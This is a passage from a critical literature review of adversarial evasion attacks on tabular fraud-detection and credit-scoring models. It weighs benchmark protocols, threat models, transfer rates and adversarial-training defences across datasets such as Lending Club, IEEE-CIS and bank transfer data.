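| Lending Club | C2 | 0.105 | 100% | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | A | 0.075 | 0% | 0 |
| IEEE-CIS | C1 | 0.079 | 45.3% | 93.7 |
| IEEE-CIS | C2 | 0.412 | 100% | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | A | 0.005 | 0% | 0 |
| Sparkov | C1 | 0.440 | 100% | 17.0 |
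| Sparkov | C2 | 0.501 | 100% | 13.0 |

On Lending Club, filtering after the attack (Protocol B) also leaves 3.7 valid flips, so a researcher who used it would think the network was nearly safe. Enforcing the rules during the attack yields 2,832.3 valid flips. PR-AUC is 0.105 whether or not the attack obeys the rules, about half of what a random ranking would score, so obeying them did not weaken the attack.

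The mask takes options away from the attacker but raises the count of valid flips, because the share of flips that were valid rose from 73.2% under C1 to 100% under C2. The total number of flips was about 2,830 in both cases, so the features a borrower controls were enough on their own to fool the network. C1 corrects only the instalment, so the attack can still break other rules, for example by giving a borrower more open accounts than accounts in total. The mask presumably freezes the columns involved.

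On IEEE-CIS, the mask had the opposite effect, cutting valid flips from 93.7 to 4.3 and bringing PR-AUC almost back to its clean value. Zeng and colleagues conclude that this network relies mainly on features a fraudster can't change. They may be right, but the result depends heavily on the mask, which they describe as conservative. Vesta hid the meaning of most columns, so outsiders can't be sure which ones a fraudster controls, and a mask that allowed changes to more columns could produce many more flips.

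On Sparkov, most of the damage under Protocol A came from impossible categories. Once each payment had to have one merchant category and one state, PR-AUC recovered from 0.005 to 0.440. But with a budget of 0.1, this correction also prevents the attacker from ever switching to another category, although a real fraudster can choose a different kind of shop. The attack can change (1, 0) only to (0.9, 0.1), and the correction turns this back into (1, 0). An evolutionary search such as MoEvA2 avoids this problem because it can try whole categories.

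### Why anonymised card data can't support this test

On the European card data, Protocols A and B give identical results, and every altered record counts as valid. There are no rules to check, because the 28 main columns are principal components with secret weights.

Suppose a dataset had only two original features, a rescaled amount a and a yes-or-no flag b for online payments, and published two components instead:

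V1 = 0.6a + 0.8b and V2 = 0.8a − 0.6b

Raising V1 by 0.1 and leaving V2 alone changes a by 0.06 and b by 0.08. An online payment then has a flag of 1.08, which is impossible, but only someone who knows the weights can see this. Without the weights, it is also hard to tell which changes a fraudster could make, because each component mixes features the fraudster controls with features the bank holds. Assigning a cost to a change in V1 is just as hard, since nobody can buy one.

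Zeng and colleagues use the dataset only as a control, which is reasonable. The drop in PR-AUC on it, from 0.683 to 0.598, means little because a test set of this size contains about ten frauds, and the scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.19 before the attack and 0.26 after.

### How far to trust the FraudBench figures

The difference between 3.7 and 2,832.3 flips is good evidence against filtering afterwards, and it is large enough for three seeds to establish. It is weaker evidence about how many bad loans would get through, because a flip doesn't have to be from "default" to "repaid". A good borrower whom the attack makes look risky also counts. Of the roughly 26,800 loans in the test set, about 5,400 ended in default. If all the flips were defaulters who now looked safe, the attack would have got more than half of the bad loans through, but the share would be much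 lower if many of the flips were good borrowers. TabularBench avoids this ambiguity by attacking only one class.

The contrast also makes constrained attacks look newer than they are. Zeng and colleagues describe the attack in Protocol A as unmodified CAPGD, but CAPGD in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* already included a step that repairs values set by a formula, such as the instalment. Zeng's team must have run it without the Lending Club rules. The claim of an equal budget isn't quite exact either. Their procedure checks the budget before recalculating the instalment, so the instalment may end up more than a tenth of a standard deviation from its original value.

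Protocol B's PR-AUC probably measures mainly performance on unaltered records. On IEEE-CIS, none of the altered records was valid, so filtering should have left nothing to score. Yet the reported PR-AUC is 0.433, the same as on clean data. The benchmark probably puts the original record back when the altered one is invalid.

This affects the finding that the protocol changes which model looks best. Under Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, the neural network ranked first on IEEE-CIS with Protocol A (0.109) and XGBoost ranked last (0.037). With Protocol B, XGBoost led the neural network by 0.548 to 0.432. The reversal may show only that XGBoost classifies better when not under attack.

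Zeng and colleagues did not run Square Attack with the rules built in, and CAPGD can't attack XGBoost because decision trees have no gradient. FraudBench therefore doesn't measure how well tree models, a common choice for fraud detection, resist an attacker who obeys the rules. Without the rules, the results depend on the attack. On the European card data, XGBoost's PR-AUC was 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's final decisions. HopSkipJump looks for the smallest change that alters a decision, and Zeng and colleagues don't specify whether those changes stayed within the budget of 0.1.

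Adversarial training was the best defence for the neural network on all three datasets with rules. Under Protocol C2, it raised PR-AUC from 0.105 to 0.316 on Lending Club, from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.501 to 0.577 on Sparkov. The defended scores on Lending Club and IEEE-CIS are slightly higher than the undefended network's scores on clean data. A defence rarely does that well, so someone should repeat the test with more than ten attack steps and with an evolutionary search before relying on the result. Clipping values more than three standard deviations from the average did not help, which is expected because the attack moves each value by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

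The budget is not tied to money. It allows the same change to a €10 payment as to a €5,000 one, and an attack counts as equally successful whether the fraudster keeps the stolen sum or gives up most of it. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future work base budgets on profit and cost. They also split the data at random instead of by date, so the networks may have trained on payments made after the test payments.

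## Do findings on public fraud data hold in deployed systems?

FraudBench and TabularBench attacked models that researchers had trained themselves. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) also attacked a fraud detector in production, and reported a success rate of 13.6%. In the paper's main experiments, the attacks had produced a successful adversarial example for every fraud that the target model originally caught.

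### From every fraud to one in seven

Lunghi and colleagues identify the data in the Sony researchers' main experiments as a public set of German loans, much smaller and less imbalanced than most bank data. The attacker has the training data but doesn't know what kind of model the target is, so they build the attack on a surrogate model and transfer it to the target. The attacker can't change fields that the system fills in, such as a discount rate.

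Cartella and colleagues started from three attacks in a public software library designed mainly for images: Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and ZOO, which estimates gradients from a model's output probabilities. None of them needs access to the gradient, so all three can attack decision trees. They did badly at first because the library uses a probability of 0.5 as the classifier's decision threshold. Fraud is so rare that a detector gives most payments a very low score, so banks set the threshold far below 0.5. If the threshold is 0.1 and a fraud scores 0.8, the standard attack stops when the score reaches 0.49 and reports success, but the detector still flags the payment.

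Cartella and colleagues gave the attacks the real threshold. ZOO also needed a new loss, because in a direct attack its usual loss is

max(log p(fraud) − log p(genuine), 0)

This reaches zero as soon as the two probabilities are equal, so the search has no reason to continue from 0.5 down to 0.1.

The attack was also designed to get altered transactions past human investigators. It replaced the usual norm with one that gives more weight to the fields they often check, which reduced the number of such fields it changed by up to 64% compared with existing methods.

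The success rate may have fallen to 13.6% partly because the production model differed from the surrogate, and perhaps also because it handled different data from the public loans. But an attack that works about one time in seven can still be profitable. If each attempt uses up a stolen card that costs €20, the fraudster breaks even when a successful payment brings in €147 (20/0.136). The 13.6% is therefore good evidence that such attacks can work on a deployed system, though a result from one system can't show how often they would work on others.

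### A transfer rate based on 36 frauds

Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, report that a much higher share of attacks, 94%, transferred between two models trained on the European card data. They ran FGSM with full access to a logistic regression, a linear classifier, and lowered its recall from 92% to 56%. They then tried the successful adversarial examples on a random forest, and 34 out of 36 fooled it too.

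The 94% excludes every fraud on which the first attack failed. The logistic regression had caught about 90 of the roughly 98 frauds in the test set, and about 38% of those 90 got past both models. Both models were trained on the same public table, whereas a bank trains its detector on its own customers' data. The random forest's baseline is also in doubt, because the paper gives its recall as 95% but the accompanying counts show no missed frauds.

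The attack moves every column by 2.2, which is a large change, although Fok and colleagues call it subtle. They print one fraudulent payment before and after the attack. Its 28 principal components originally had a Euclidean length of 10.7, which is its distance from an average payment, since the components average zero. The attack changed those components by a length of 11.6, so it moved the record further than the original was from an average payment. The amount fell only from 19.73 to 17.53. Almost all of the change was in the anonymised components, which no fraudster can set directly.

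In another respect, the attack was too weak. Recall stayed at 56% however far Fok and colleagues raised the budget above 2.2. A correct FGSM attack on a linear model can't level off, because each fraud's score keeps falling as the budget grows, until the model labels it legitimate. The likely cause is the rounding problem that AutoAttack's DLR loss avoids. When the model is almost certain that a record is fraud, the gradient rounds to zero and FGSM leaves the record unchanged. The study therefore probably understates what an attacker with full access could do to this model, and it gives little evidence about what a card thief could do to a bank.

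### An attacker who learns from refusals

A thief with a stolen card usually cannot see the fraud detector's gradients, its training data or the victim's spending history. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack designed for this situation. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour based on the rewards.

The threat model divides a payment's features into three groups. The attacker controls some, such as the amount, and can see but not change others, such as card details. The rest, typically summaries of the card's past payments or of recent activity at the shop's terminal, are unknown to the attacker. The attacker understands in general how the detector builds its features but doesn't know the trained model.

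In each round, the program receives a new card and proposes a payment by choosing values for the features it controls. It gets a reward of 1 if the detector accepts the payment and 0 if not, then updates its strategy. The program has no original record to alter and no perturbation budget, because a thief can buy whatever the detector will accept. This is closer to card fraud than making a small change to an existing payment is.

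Lunghi and colleagues tested the attack on simulated card payments, the European card data and artificial clusters of points. The detector combined a random forest or a neural network with a rule that refused payments with extreme values. They compared the attack with mimicry, which draws values at random from a distribution fitted to genuine payments. The table shows the share of fraudulent payments accepted in the simulated data.

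| Detector | Card and terminal history | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Attacker controls it | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Random forest | Unknown to attacker | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Neural network | Attacker controls it | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Neural network | Unknown to attacker | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

An attacker without the history gained little from 4,000 attempts against the random forest. The 28% success rate isn't far above what a careless thief might achieve, since the model missed 18% of frauds in an ordinary test. About 2,880 of the payments failed, and in this threat model a refusal can also block the card. The neural network accepted 80% of the first 300 payments, so only about 60 failed. The two models had almost the same recall before the attack (82% and 81%), so a bank would have had no reason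 to expect such different results.

In the simulation, an attacker who could see the victim's history but not change it did no better than one who couldn't see it. Lunghi and colleagues explain that their simulator creates customers and terminals independently, so the history contains no clue about which payments would look normal. A real victim's history might well contain such clues, and this experiment can't measure how much they would help an attacker.

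On the European card data, the components the attacker could control were chosen at random. When the attacker could see but not change a quarter of the features, and half were unknown, the attack's success rate over 4,000 attempts averaged 64% against the random forest and 96% against the neural network. This shows that the method can work with missing information, but a real thief would not control a random selection of principal components.

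They also rebalanced all the data so that half the payments were frauds. On the simulated data, the random forest had 95% precision and 82% recall, which means it flagged about 4.3% of genuine payments. At a real fraud rate of 0.2%, it would raise about 26 false alarms for every fraud it caught. A bank whose investigators check 100 alerts a day would have to flag far fewer payments and would miss more fraud, so a deployed detector might be easier to evade than the one tested.

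### Real bank customers with synthetic frauds

*Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) came closer to the conditions of a working bank by using online transfers from a large banking group. The data covered 548,833 transfers by 53,243 customers in 2012 and 2013, and 470,801 by 58,481 customers in 2014 and 2015. It contained no known frauds, so the researchers added synthetic ones, amounting to about 1% of transfers. They worked with banking experts to base these on two common schemes. In one, a criminal steals a customer's login details and makes transfers from another device. In the other, malware on the customer's own device hijacks their transfers.

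The bank's detectors score each transfer together with the customer's recent activity, which causes a problem for ordinary attacks. Suppose a customer has made 11 transfers this month, totalling €660, and the detector uses the count, total and average after the next transfer. An attack that changes these features independently might set them to 12, €1,100 and €70. No transfer can produce that combination, because 12 transfers totalling €1,100 average about €92.

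Carminati and colleagues therefore worked with the transfers themselves. Their attacker trains a surrogate detector, calculates how each candidate transfer would look alongside the victim's history, and submits only those the surrogate accepts. They compared four levels of attacker knowledge.

| Attacker | Data for the surrogate | Knows the detector's features | Knows the trained model | Victim's history |
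|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Old or from another bank | No | No | One month |
| Black-box with data | The bank's own | No | No | Full |
| Grey-box | Not the bank's own | Yes | No | One month |
| White-box | The bank's own | Yes | Yes | Full |

Between 60% and 100% of the attacks succeeded, depending mainly on the detector. Giving the attacker more knowledge made little difference until the attacker knew everything. This is evidence that transfer attacks work on realistic bank data, and that a bank can't rely on secrecy about its features or training data to stop them.

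Even the weakest attacker had a month of the victim's transfers, so the result doesn't show that a bank can stop worrying about leaked customer histories. Among customers with more than five transfers a month, the median was 11 transfers, so a month of data is a short list that anyone logged into the account could read.

*Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) used data from one of Italy's largest banks to test attacks that imitate a customer's normal behaviour. It found such attacks feasible and examined their cost and the effort they require.

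The evasion rates in the 2020 study are far above the 13.6% that Cartella and colleagues achieved in production, but the two studies gave their attackers different advantages. In the 2020 study, attackers controlled a victim's account and could fit a fraud to that person's habits. The tests also took place offline, with detectors trained on synthetic frauds similar to those the researchers expected, so the rates may not hold for a detector trained on the bank's confirmed fraud cases.

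### How much can a fraudster find out?

In their 2023 paper, Lunghi and colleagues argue that fraud detection gives an attacker much less to work with than image classification does. One of them worked at the payment company Worldline. Their argument has several parts:

- Attempts cost money. An attacker can send thousands of pictures to an image classifier, but a thief needs a stolen or cloned card, and the bank may block it. Automatic checks also limit how quickly a thief can use each card.
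- Some features are out of sight. A detector may use the average number of recent frauds at a shop's terminal, which neither customers nor thieves normally know.
- Answers can mislead. A payment may go through, only for an investigator to block the card later. If the thief has made five payments by then, it is hard to tell which one caused the block.
- The target changes. Banks retrain their models, so what a thief learned last week may no longer apply.

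These limits are a serious problem for attacks such as MoEvA2, which need thousands of queries for each record. They also affect profit, because a thief earns nothing from a payment that tests the detector but doesn't go through.

An attacker can get around some of the limits. An intern could collect information from inside the bank, which is the example Carminati and colleagues give for their white-box scenario. Malware or phishing could reveal a victim's history. An old leaked dataset, or one from another bank, could help train the surrogate.

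An attacker could learn more by testing the detector repeatedly. Lunghi and colleagues point out that a gang with enough cards could use each one only once while studying the detector. Each delayed block would then refer to a single payment, and the gang might finish before the bank retrained its model. The gang could also estimate how card histories vary without knowing any particular history. Lunghi and colleagues consider an unlimited supply of cards unrealistic, but they ask how many an attacker would need.

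In the FRAUD-RLA simulation, the attack succeeded against a neural network within a few hundred attempts, but 4,000 were not enough against a random forest when the history was hidden. A real attacker could need more attempts, because the simulated one learns immediately whether each payment succeeded, without waiting for an investigator.

The FRAUD-RLA study also questions how realistic the attacks by Carminati and colleagues are, since they involve infecting a victim's device and watching their payments. This takes much more work than stealing or cloning a card, so fewer criminals could do it, and less often. Some detectors also use the history of the shop's terminal, which malware on the victim's device wouldn't reveal. The study cites earlier evidence that most fraudsters seem to ignore a cardholder's habits when they first use a stolen card.

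This makes hidden history a better defence against many low-effort attacks than against a patient attack on a few wealthy customers. A bank could reasonably worry about both, but it would need different evidence for each. Tests that simulate stolen cards should hide the history from the attacker, and tests that simulate compromised accounts should reveal it.

Researchers also disagree about whether a fraudulent record has to look normal to a person. Cartella and colleagues tried to avoid changing the fields that investigators check. The FRAUD-RLA study drops this requirement because investigators see only the few payments that the system ranks as most suspicious. The second view seems more realistic for card payments. But a person may check a large loan application whatever its score, and then the altered record's appearance matters.

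Overestimating the threat also harms banks. Lunghi and colleagues warn that a defence can lower accuracy on ordinary payments, which means more false alarms or more missed fraud every day, even if nobody ever attempts the attack it was meant to stop.

### Do defences carry over to another lender?

None of these attack studies reports testing a defence on a deployed fraud detector. The closest available evidence is about whether a defence that works on one lender's public data also works on another's. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) tested adversarial training on 396,030 Lending Club loans and repeated the experiment on a smaller set from Prosper, another US company that arranges loans between individuals.

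The attacks changed only fields that a borrower might misstate, such as income, existing debt and the purpose of the loan. They included FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that alters the model's prediction, and salt-and-pepper noise, which sets some fields to their highest or lowest values or swaps a category. One version of the defence used FGSM examples for training, and another used a mixture of attacks. Both left 80% of the training data unaltered.

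The table gives the neural network's ROC-AUC for ranking loans that default as riskier than loans that borrowers repay.

| Lender and training | Clean | FGSM | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club, ordinary | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 0.855 |
| Lending Club, FGSM | 0.897 | 0.952 | 0.891 | 0.852 |
| Lending Club, mixed | 0.899 | 0.912 | 0.898 | 0.867 |
| Prosper, ordinary | 0.698 | 0.588 | 0.545 | 0.690 |
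| Prosper, FGSM | 0.705 | 0.811 | 0.767 | 0.697 |
| Prosper, mixed | 0.699 | 0.761 | 0.759 | 0.691 |

For both lenders, training on FGSM examples helped most against FGSM and PGD and hardly at all against salt-and-pepper noise, while mixed training gave smaller but more even gains. A lender that tested its defence only against the attack used in training would therefore overestimate its protection.

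Other results differed between Lending Club and Prosper. FGSM lowered the undefended network's score by 0.028 on Lending Club and by 0.110 on Prosper. Salt-and-pepper noise was the most damaging attack on the Lending Club network but almost harmless on Prosper, although Niewzwaag and colleagues describe the order of the attacks as similar. The best model also differed. A transformer trained on FGSM examples scored 0.980 under FGSM on Lending Club, higher than the neural network, but 0.712 on Prosper, much lower than the neural network.

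The scores under FGSM reveal a more serious problem, because the defended neural network did better on attacked loans than on clean ones for both lenders. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM and PGD shift the fields by a fixed amount, which the network learns to recognise. Their detailed results support this, since the network correctly classified exactly the same share of repaid loans with and without the attack. The attack therefore seems to have altered only the loans that ended in default, which would let the network identify defaults by the shift.

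On Lending Club, the network trained on FGSM examples caught 68.4% of defaults when borrowers left their applications alone and 84.7% when they used the attack. A borrower who knew about the defence would not use the attack. Some image networks trained on single-step attacks had the same defect. The large gains on Prosper may therefore mean that the defect, rather than the protection, carried over to a second lender. The gains against DeepFool on Lending Club are more believable because DeepFool doesn't apply a fixed shift, but they are much smaller.

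The size of the changes is another reason for caution. Niewzwaag and colleagues rescaled each field to between 0 and 1 and let the attack move it by 0.1. The highest income in their raw data is about $8.7 million, and the average is about $74,000. Unless their filter for implausible values removed the top incomes, the attack could add up to $870,000 to a borrower's stated income. They recommend that each lender validate its own model, which seems right given how much changed between the two datasets.

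Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, reports that adversarial training improves a credit model, but the evidence is weak. The loan dataset is unnamed, and the paper discusses fraud detection without giving separate results for it. PGD lowered ROC-AUC from 0.735 to 0.658 before adversarial training and from 0.743 to 0.666 afterwards. The drop was 0.077 both times, so the training made the model slightly better overall but no more resistant to the attack.

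Baviskar also tries to measure the damage in money, which few other studies do, and finds that PGD raised the expected loss on the loans by about 5%. The expected loss on a loan is

probability of default × share of the debt lost in a default × amount owed

The probability appears to come from the attacked model. If so, the 5% is a change in the model's forecast, not money lost to dishonest borrowers. A borrower who tricks the model into rating a bad loan as safe would lower this forecast. The attack here could cause errors in either direction, and it probably raised the forecast by making many good borrowers look risky.
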